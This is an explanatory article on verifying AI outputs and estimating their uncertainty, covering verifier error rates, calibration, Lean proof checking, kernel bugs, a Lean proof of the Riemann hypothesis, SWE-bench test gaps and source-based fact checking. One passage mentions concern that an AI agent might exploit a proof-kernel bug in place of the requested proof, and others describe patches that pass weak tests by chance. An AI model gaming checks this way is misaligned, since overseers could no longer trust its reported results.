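# Verifying the outputs of AI systems and the role of uncertainty estimation

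## What it means to verify an answer and to estimate its uncertainty

Output verification means checking a particular answer from an AI system against a stated standard of correctness. Uncertainty estimation means giving an answer a number that expresses how likely it is to be right, usually without checking it. Both matter most for language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. A language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so readers need more than the answer itself to judge whether they can rely on it.

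Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that decides whether a given year is a leap year, and the model returns one line of code that tests whether the year is divisible by four. To verify the function, the programmer checks it against the rule of the Gregorian calendar, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function fails because it classes 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. The programmer can estimate how likely the function is to be right before looking up any rule. For example, the model may get nine in ten requests of this sort right, or it may have written the same line on ten separate attempts. Such facts support an estimate of, say, 90%, which may have been reasonable even though this function is wrong.

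An answer's specification is the written standard it must meet, and the answering model is the model that produced it. Checking one answer differs from evaluating a system, which means running the model on many questions with known answers and reporting the share it gets right. A score of 90% is an average over the whole set, so it can't be used to tell which later answers will be wrong. It does provide a starting estimate of how likely an unchecked answer is to be right, and the value of any later check depends on that estimate.

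### The older meaning of the words

Engineers used the terms verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for decades before anyone applied them to chatbots. They used them for computational models, which are programs that solve equations to predict how a physical system will behave. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives the standard definitions. Verification means determining whether the program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model. Its two parts are code verification, which checks whether the code implements the intended algorithms, and solution verification, which measures how accurately those algorithms solve the equations for the quantity the user cares about. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification means estimating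 the size of the uncertainties in a computed quantity, with the aim of accounting for every source and showing how much each contributes.

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, describe verification as solving the equations correctly and validation as solving the correct equations. Their running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. To verify the code, a modeller runs it on an artificial problem whose exact solution is known. The code can pass this test even if its equations don't describe the real glacier, so the model also needs validation. For this, the modeller fits the model to measured surface speeds and then compares its predictions with other measurements, such as the recent movement of the line where the ice leaves the ground. Uncertainty quantification then gives a range around the forecast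 of the glacier's mass in 2100.

Quantified uncertainty cannot replace the other two. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024), a talk from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, lists questions that quantifying uncertainty leaves unaddressed: whether the modellers are solving the right problem, whether the model represents the important physics, whether the code has bugs, and how large the numerical errors are. Similarly, a model could be 99% sure, with good reason, that its leap-year function tests for divisibility by four, even if the programmer needed a different rule.

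### From programs to single answers

Learned models fit the older scheme badly. Acquesta notes that they do not start with equations, so there are none for the code to solve correctly, as verification originally required. Developers have mostly measured accuracy on data held back from training instead. Jakeman and colleagues call this insufficient, because one test score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reports that there are very few quantitative metrics for judging the verification, validation or uncertainty quantification of learned models. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) now has a subcommittee on machine learning in its standards programme, *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, alongside those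 on solid mechanics and medical devices.

A more basic difficulty is that for many tasks it is difficult or impossible to define the right output for each input. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, cites a survey in which engineers named this "lack of an oracle" among the main obstacles in machine learning. Leap years have an agreed definition, for example, but two colleagues would not define a good meeting summary in the same words.

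Definitions of verification have begun to cover a program's outputs as well as its code. In the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), verification still covers correct implementation, but it also requires that a model's outputs agree with physical principles such as the conservation of energy. The report treats both verification and uncertainty quantification as parts of assurance, the evidence-based demonstration that a system is fit for a stated purpose, judged by acceptance criteria set in advance.

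In research on language models, verifying means judging whether one response to one problem is correct, without inspecting the program that produced it. The meaning of uncertainty has narrowed too. An engineer wants a range for a computed quantity and an account of the sources of its uncertainty, but work on language models usually gives a single number, the probability that the answer is correct. Much of this work no longer uses a separate name for validation, but it still faces the question of whether the specification captures what the user wanted. In mathematics, for example, proofs can be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A flawless proof can therefore establish a statement that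 does not express the intended problem.

### Verifiers and their error rates

A verifier is any procedure, program, model or person that takes a question and an answer and accepts, rejects or scores the answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents a verifier as a function V(x, r), where x is the problem and r is the response, which returns 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Some verifiers also take the known correct answer as an input. This is common in training and testing but rare in ordinary use, where the user seldom knows the correct answer. Researchers therefore test a verifier on questions whose answers they know, then rely on it for questions whose answers they don't know.

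Two rates describe how well a verifier performs: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance. The share of wrong answers accepted is 1 − TNR, which many papers call the false positive rate. Suppose the programmer tests the faulty leap-year function on 2023 and 2024 only. The function returns the right result both times, so the test falsely accepts it. The opposite error occurs when a checker compares text literally and rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

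A single accuracy figure doesn't separate how often a verifier accepts correct answers (the true positive rate, or TPR) from how often it rejects incorrect ones (the true negative rate, or TNR). A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, and if 90% of the answers are correct, its accuracy is 90% even though it catches no errors.

A verifier's TPR and TNR also depend on the problems and on which model wrote the solutions. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The weaker model tended to contradict itself, while the stronger one made its mistakes within orderly, consistent reasoning. Verifiers also had a lower TPR on hard problems, where they recognised correct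 answers less often. These are all older models, so the figures will have dated, but anyone who quotes a TNR still needs to say which model's errors it was measured on.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number meant to reflect the probability that an answer is correct. It can come from the model that gave the answer, a separate program or a verifier. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for instance, each verifier returned a verdict of correct or incorrect and an estimated probability that the answer was correct, but the main analysis used only the verdict.

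Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If a model assigns 80% confidence to a thousand answers and about 800 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. But calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

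The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that second ability, telling right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The model that always reports 70% has an AUROC of 0.5 if ties count as half. A model that gave 51% to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but would generally be poorly calibrated. The formulas for scoring confidence build on these two ideas.

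### How far to trust an accepted answer

A user who sees that a verifier has accepted an answer wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct. The TPR is the fraction of correct answers that the verifier accepts, so it does not give this probability.

Let p be the share of the answering model's answers that are correct before any check, and take 1,000 answers with p = 0.8. Of these, 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 accepts 760 of the correct ones. If its TNR is 0.6, it rejects 120 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 80. It has accepted 840 answers, of which 760 are correct, or about 90%. Now give the same verifier a harder set of questions, on which p = 0.3. It accepts 285 of the 300 correct answers and 280 of the 700 wrong ones, so that an accepted answer is correct about half the time. In general,

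P(correct | accepted) = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

The numerator counts correct acceptances and the denominator counts all acceptances. Replacing TPR with 1 − TPR and 1 − TNR with TNR gives the corresponding formula for rejected answers. The results for this verifier are as follows.

| Share correct before the check (p) | Share correct among accepted answers | Share correct among rejected answers |
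|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the formula from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, and puts it in a form that is easier to remember. Odds are the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. Acceptance multiplies the odds by TPR / (1 − TNR), which in the example is 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4. Odds of 4 to 1 become 9.5 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 become roughly even. The verifier contributes only this multiplier, which is infinite only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, an accepted answer may still be wrong, and the user has to weigh the verdict together with what they knew before.

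In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define the verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus p. In the worked example, the gain is about 0.10 when p is 0.8 and about 0.20 when p is 0.3, so the check helps more on the harder questions, but only about half of the accepted answers to those questions are correct. To test whether the gain predicts improvement in practice, they paired 12 answering models with 12 verifying models and had each answering model retry, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted. Predicted and observed improvements were correlated, more strongly at ten attempts than at three, which fits the theory because the formula assumes unlimited retries.

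Measured error rates can be worse than those in the example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports on eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 1.8. This raises a 30% probability of being correct to 44%, or an 80% probability to 88%.

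Whether repeating a check adds evidence depends on the task and cannot be determined from the odds formula. By Aksu's argument, two verifiers that each multiply the odds by 2.4 would together multiply them by about 5.6, so an answer that starts at 30% and passes both would reach about 71%. This requires the verifiers to err independently, which the judges on MATH-500 did not do. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, whereas independent errors at the average rate would have produced about 15%. Taking the majority of nine calls to the judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more than that of correct ones, so the multiplier fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure helped, reducing the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

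The share p limits a checker's usefulness even more when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studied programs and models that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. It calls a flagged reference a "positive", the reverse of the usage above. The most precise independent checker, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 47.6% of the fabricated references and 5% of the genuine ones. At a fabrication rate of 2%, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, 20 of every 1,000 references are fabricated. The checker would flag nine or ten of them, but also 49 of the 980 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. Accepting only unflagged references would raise the chance that an accepted reference is genuine from 98% to just under 99%. The detection rates come mostly from fabrications that the researchers constructed, so performance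 on real papers may differ, but no plausible correction would make a flag enough to establish that a reference is fabricated. The researchers recommend that a person review every flag.

When the formula is applied to a single answer, p can come from a benchmark average or from a confidence score for that answer. The TPR and TNR should come from similar problems, because pooled rates mislead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that, for a verifier of software repairs, using separate rates for each problem cut the error in forecasts of success from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

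### What an answer can be compared with

Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare a response with, and a slight extension of this principle can classify methods across the whole field. An answer can be checked against a formal rule, a test, a source, another model's judgement, a person's judgement, or the answering model's own state, and the leap-year function can be checked against all six.

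A formal rule covers every case at once. A proof checker could establish that the function matches the calendar's definition for all years, but it would reject this function because no such proof exists. Simpler rules extract a final answer and compare it with an answer key. They seldom accept wrong answers, but they do reject correct ones in an unexpected format. On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, and that the checkers accept on average 86 to 93% of the correct answers.

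Tests run the answer on selected cases. They are easy to write for code, but they miss errors in cases that nobody selected, such as the year 1900 in a leap-year function. Researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 80-fold. Measured success rates dropped by up to 29% because some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

A verifier usually checks a factual claim against a source, such as an almanac for the calendar rule or a database for a citation. The result depends on which part of the source the verifier consults. The simplest tool that Kim and colleagues tried checks only whether a reference's digital identifier leads anywhere. It caught 22% of the faulty references, because a fabricated title can have a working identifier.

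When no rule, test or source is available, another model can judge the answer. This works for almost any kind of text, but the model tends to accept wrong answers. The survey reports that, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. People can also judge answers, though more slowly, and they often supply the labels against which other methods are measured. By one estimate that the survey cites, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong.

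The method for checking an answer usually depends on the kind of question. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact text matching for one set of factual questions, symbolic comparison for mathematics, a language model as judge for trivia and medical exams, and running test cases for code.

Comparing an answer with the answering model's own state differs from other checks because it uses nothing outside the model. The evidence may be the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the agreement among several attempts at the same question, or a confidence percentage the model gives when asked. Uncertainty estimation relies on this evidence, which is easy to obtain and available even for questions that no rule, source or expert covers. Self-verification, in which the answering model judges its own answer, falls between verification and uncertainty estimation.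 But a model that has learned the wrong rule for leap years can write "divisible by four" with high probability, repeat it on every attempt, and give a high confidence percentage.

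## Checking answers with proofs, tests and executable rules

A proof checker would reject the faulty leap-year function no matter how confident the model was in it. Test suites and small rule-checking programs also compute their results, but they cover less of the specification than a proof does. A rule often checks only for some feature that correct answers tend to have.

### How a machine checks a proof

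A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, starts with a formal statement of what is to be proved. For the leap-year function, the statement would be that, for every whole number n, the function returns "true" exactly when n is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. The statement still has to be proved, because Lean also lets users write false statements.

The author then supplies a proof, usually as a list of commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify both sides". Lean translates these commands into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in which every step applies one basic rule. A step might combine a proof that A implies B with a proof of A to give a proof of B. The translating software is large and may have bugs, but nobody needs to trust it, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that every step in the finished term fits its rule. In the example,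 it checks that the first proof proves "A implies B" and that the second proves the same A. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel doesn't search for proofs or use any information about the subject, so a long or strange argument only takes more computing time to check.

The kernel accepts a proof relative to axioms, which are statements it takes without proof. Lean's three standard axioms make two statements equal if each implies the other, let a proof pick an element from any collection that has one, and let a proof group related objects and treat them as equal. Users can declare more. The word "sorry", which fills a gap in an unfinished proof, also counts as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore advises users to print the axioms on which a theorem depends. The list will show whether the theorem relies on "sorry" anywhere, even in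 another file.

How much more checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. In everyday work, it is enough that the code compiles and two blue ticks appear beside the theorem. But Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles, including changing how Lean interprets the statement. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for both. The user writes the statement in a trusted file called the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, replays it through Lean's kernel and checks that it proves the theorem in the challenge. Comparator's settings also list the axioms a proof may use, according to the documentation on Reservoir, the Lean package index.

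### The statement and what its author meant

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that contains a small mistake: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt at a proof would fail. A mistake that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it exists and will pass every check.

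This kind of gap can also arise without anyone making a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems come with code, and for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that it compiled could have assumed so.

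An expert can usually read a statement quickly if a trusted library already defines its terms. The main such library is Mathlib, which human experts check carefully. Statements that need definitions from outside Mathlib take more work to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author considers the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This view is reasonable because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but the proof is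 weaker evidence than a careful reading. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs and that people still need to verify that the formalisations match the original papers.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check on one kind of definition, which let a proof derive a contradiction and from that any statement. Chris Bailey independently wrote the second commonly used kernel, nanoda, in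 Rust. It also accepted the disproof. It did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed, and the disproof exploited both bugs.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) reported knowing of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared using one to towing a spare car that also fails to start. de Moura supplied counterexamples two days later. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz episode supports a narrower conclusion than Paulson's: as with repeated verifiers in general, a second check adds evidence to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's. The proof got past both kernels only because of two separate bugs, and an up-to-date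 nanoda would have rejected it.

Lean's developers have since applied the method to the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote under close supervision. A proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. The proof doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so there is also a Rust version, con-ron, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

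Even then, some things must be taken on trust. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.

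People also worried that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of doing the proof it was asked for. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, calls this theoretical so far and had seen no agent try it unless explicitly asked to.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had their largest public trial in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's announcement called the argument "incredibly long at the moment". The proof had about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which made it about seven times the size of Mathlib. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to Jay's report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI,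 *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

Nobody had read the 17 million lines, and nobody needed to, because, as pengowray points out in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two files contain the whole claim. One states propositions, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. Alpöge did not write the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a definition of it, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported twenty months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Under that definition, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or 1. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros,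 which the hypothesis has always excluded. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes the point.

The communities' certificate rests on four criteria from the Xena post, which had appeared the week before the proof.

| Question | How the checkers answered it | What the check guards against |
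|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | A different or weaker theorem under the same name |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof | Missing files and unfinished steps |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with a new file that imports only Mathlib | Code that changes what the statement means |
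| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, checked the export | A false step that one faulty kernel would accept |

The kernels worked on an export that contained only data, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the log of one set of checks. All the files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered its definitions. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. The proof checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes on 64.

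Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them only after Sutherland raised the limit. Slightly older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. They did not reject the proof, but they also provided no evidence that it was correct.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from the University of Waterloo's computers, where nanoda checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that found the proof. Claude only operated the checking programs; it would have been a serious weakness if Claude had judged the proof itself. The two mathematicians published the scripts, logs and file fingerprints that others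 need to repeat the work.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original, and the rest consisted of mathematical tools for that argument, many of them new to Mathlib.

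The short version's main advantage was that checking it took less time and computing power. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the short version takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory if Mathlib is already compiled. Rubinstein was also able to run comparator on the short version with all six kernels that come with Lean, and all six accepted it after five hours. Waterloo's system did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

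The rewrite adds only a little evidence that the hypothesis is true, since the original had already passed, but it helps more with understanding. Jay roughly estimates that the compact edition is equivalent to under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with 250,000 for the original. A proof of that length still needs explaining. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which is 265 pages long in its second draft, derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians could be sure of the theorem well before most of them could follow the argument.

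### What a passed test shows

Before the proof, anyone who wanted evidence for the Riemann hypothesis had to check zeros up to some limit. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, drew attention to a project that had done this in Lean up to a height of 10⁸ (a zero's height is its distance from the horizontal axis). The library had 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and took more than 240,000 hours of processor time to build. It is far longer than the full proof and does not cover zeros above the limit.

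Most software is in this position. A passed test shows that the program works on one chosen input, and the tester has to guess about the others. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction f of its possible inputs and that a tester picks n inputs at random. The chance that all n tests miss the fault is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400, so f is 0.0075. Testing 100 random years would miss the fault 47% of the time. A tester would have to try about 400 to bring that chance below 5%, but one test is enough if the tester thinks to try 1900. Measuring the share of lines that the tests execute, a common measure of coverage, doesn't help here because the function has only one line and any test executes it.

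Much of the evidence on AI code that passes its tests but is still wrong comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model writes a patch, a code change meant to fix the bug, and the grader runs tests written by the project's developers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu studied passing patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems screened by human reviewers. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed the developers' full test suite.

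They then generated new tests to find inputs on which an AI patch behaved differently from the developers' own patch, and found such inputs for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always an error, since a bug can have more than one good fix, but on inspection 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly incorrect. The weak tests had inflated the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points. *UTBoost*, another 2025 study, used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. It found 36 tasks whose tests were inadequate and 345 incorrect patches that had passed. Weak tests do more damage when a model retries until it passes, because retrying selects for incorrect patches that the tests miss.

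Developers also want more from a patch than correct behaviour. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project without changes. Common faults were missing tests and documentation, and poor code quality.

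A larger METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI patches. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also approved only about two thirds of the human patches that their projects had merged, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. Unlike human contributors, the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after comments. The result shows that passing the tests was a poor specification of what the maintainers wanted, but it does not show that half of the patches failed to fix the bug.

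Tests can also reject good code. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* why it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Human reviewers had screened the benchmark's 500 problems to remove any whose tests rejected working solutions, but when OpenAI's engineers audited 138 that models often failed, at least 59.4% still had such tests. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that it never asked for. The proportion is surely lower among the problems that models solve, but even if all the unaudited problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

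### Rules written as small programs

Many answers have neither a formal statement nor a test suite, but a short program can still check some of their properties, such as whether a required field is present or whether a response gives two different final answers. Writing these rules by hand for each task takes time. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) have a language model write the rules and then search for a good combination.

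The method needs a set of model answers with labels that mark each as correct or incorrect. From the task description and some labelled examples, a language model proposes up to three sets of short Python functions. Each function returns true or false, and a final rule, usually that all the functions must return true, decides whether to accept the answer. The system then picks the most promising set to revise, using the score

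F1 + α · √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β · (number of functions) + γ · (1 if TPR and TNR both exceed 0.5, otherwise 0)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the set accepts. In the second term, T is the total number of selections so far and t is the number of times the system has selected this set, so rarely selected sets get a bonus. The third term favours small sets. The last term rewards sets that accept more than half of the correct answers and reject more than half of the wrong ones, which a set that accepts or rejects everything cannot do. The weights α, β and γ are tuned for each task.

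After the system selects a set of functions, a language model acting as critic diagnoses its faults using the set's code, up to ten wrongly accepted answers and up to ten wrongly rejected ones. A second call to the model uses the diagnosis to write up to three revised sets, which join the pool. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the highest F1, or the smaller set if two are tied. The final sets had one to six functions.

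Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried five language models as rule writers. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, produced the answers on four benchmarks: AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), ComplexFuncBench (multi-step tasks such as travel bookings) and IFBench (following detailed instructions). The table shows the rule writer with the best final score on each benchmark and gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives GPT-4.1's accuracy without the rules and with them as tools for checking its drafts.

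| Benchmark (number of questions) | F1 before search | F1 after search | F1 on another model's answers | GPT-4.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (60) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 36.7% → 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (182) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 39.0% → 42.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench (240) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 61.7% → 63.3% |
| IFBench (300) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 34.7% → 51.7% |

The scores after search are biased upward because they come from the best of 27 weight settings and were measured on the same labelled answers that guided the search. The scores on another model's answers are a fairer test, but those answers were to the same questions. Not all the gains in accuracy are large. On AIME, the improvement is four more problems out of 60.

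The search also started from weak rule sets. The published figures are consistent with averaging the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. By that measure, a rule set that rejected every AIME answer would score 38.8, exactly the starting score of three of the five rule writers. Their first sets probably could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

Many of the rules check for signs of correctness rather than correctness itself. For LiveCodeBench, the best set checks that the code parses, has the form the task requires and contains no words such as "probably" or "maybe". For AIME, the best set rejects responses with several different final answers and compares the final answer with a "reference answer". A separate call to a language model fills in the fields that the rules read, and its prompt contains only the task, the problem and the response. If the reference answer came from this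 call, the model must have worked it out or copied it from the response. The verdict would then depend on a model's judgement, with the weaknesses of any model that acts as a judge, even though the Python code is deterministic.

The rule against "probably" is unusual among these methods because it uses the answering model's own expressions of doubt. A kernel's verdict on the Riemann proof would have been the same whether Claude was 50% or 99% sure of it, and a test suite's results don't depend on who wrote the code. After such a check, the main remaining uncertainties are whether the specification is right and which cases the tests cover, and a person can examine both. For the Riemann hypothesis, that meant reading a short definition that experts had already vetted. For a patch that passes its tests, it means asking which inputs nobody tried and what the maintainers wanted that the tests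 don't check.

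## Checking factual claims against sources

To check a factual claim, such as when Britain changed its calendar, a checker has to find a text that covers the question, read it, and decide whether it agrees with what the model wrote. No kernel or test suite can establish such a fact. Most automated tools split the answer into separate claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, retrieve evidence, judge each claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts.

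### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a user asks where the leap-year rule came from, and the answering model writes: "Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582. It dropped ten days from October that year and followed a proposal by the physician Aloysius Lilius. Britain adopted it in 1700."

The checker first splits the text into claims. The three sentences give four claims, because the middle one contains two. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which gave the method its present form, explains why a sentence is too large a unit. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

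Next, the checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, the checker replaces "it" with "the Gregorian calendar" and "that year" with "1582", because a search for "it dropped ten days" would find little of use. Some tools also discard text that contains nothing to check. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of a remark that little else is known about a person's whereabouts.

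The checker then searches the web, or a fixed source such as Wikipedia, for each claim. Suppose it finds one encyclopedia entry. According to the entry, Gregory XIII introduced the calendar in 1582, 15 October came directly after 4 October that year, and Britain adopted it in 1752. The entry doesn't mention Lilius.

| Claim after splitting and rewriting | What the entry contains | Verdict | Is the claim true? |
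|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582 | The same statement | Supports | Yes |
| The Gregorian calendar dropped ten days from October 1582 | 15 October came directly after 4 October | Supports | Yes |
| The Gregorian calendar followed a proposal by the physician Aloysius Lilius | Nothing | Does not settle | Yes |
| Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1700 | Britain changed over in 1752 | Contradicts | No |

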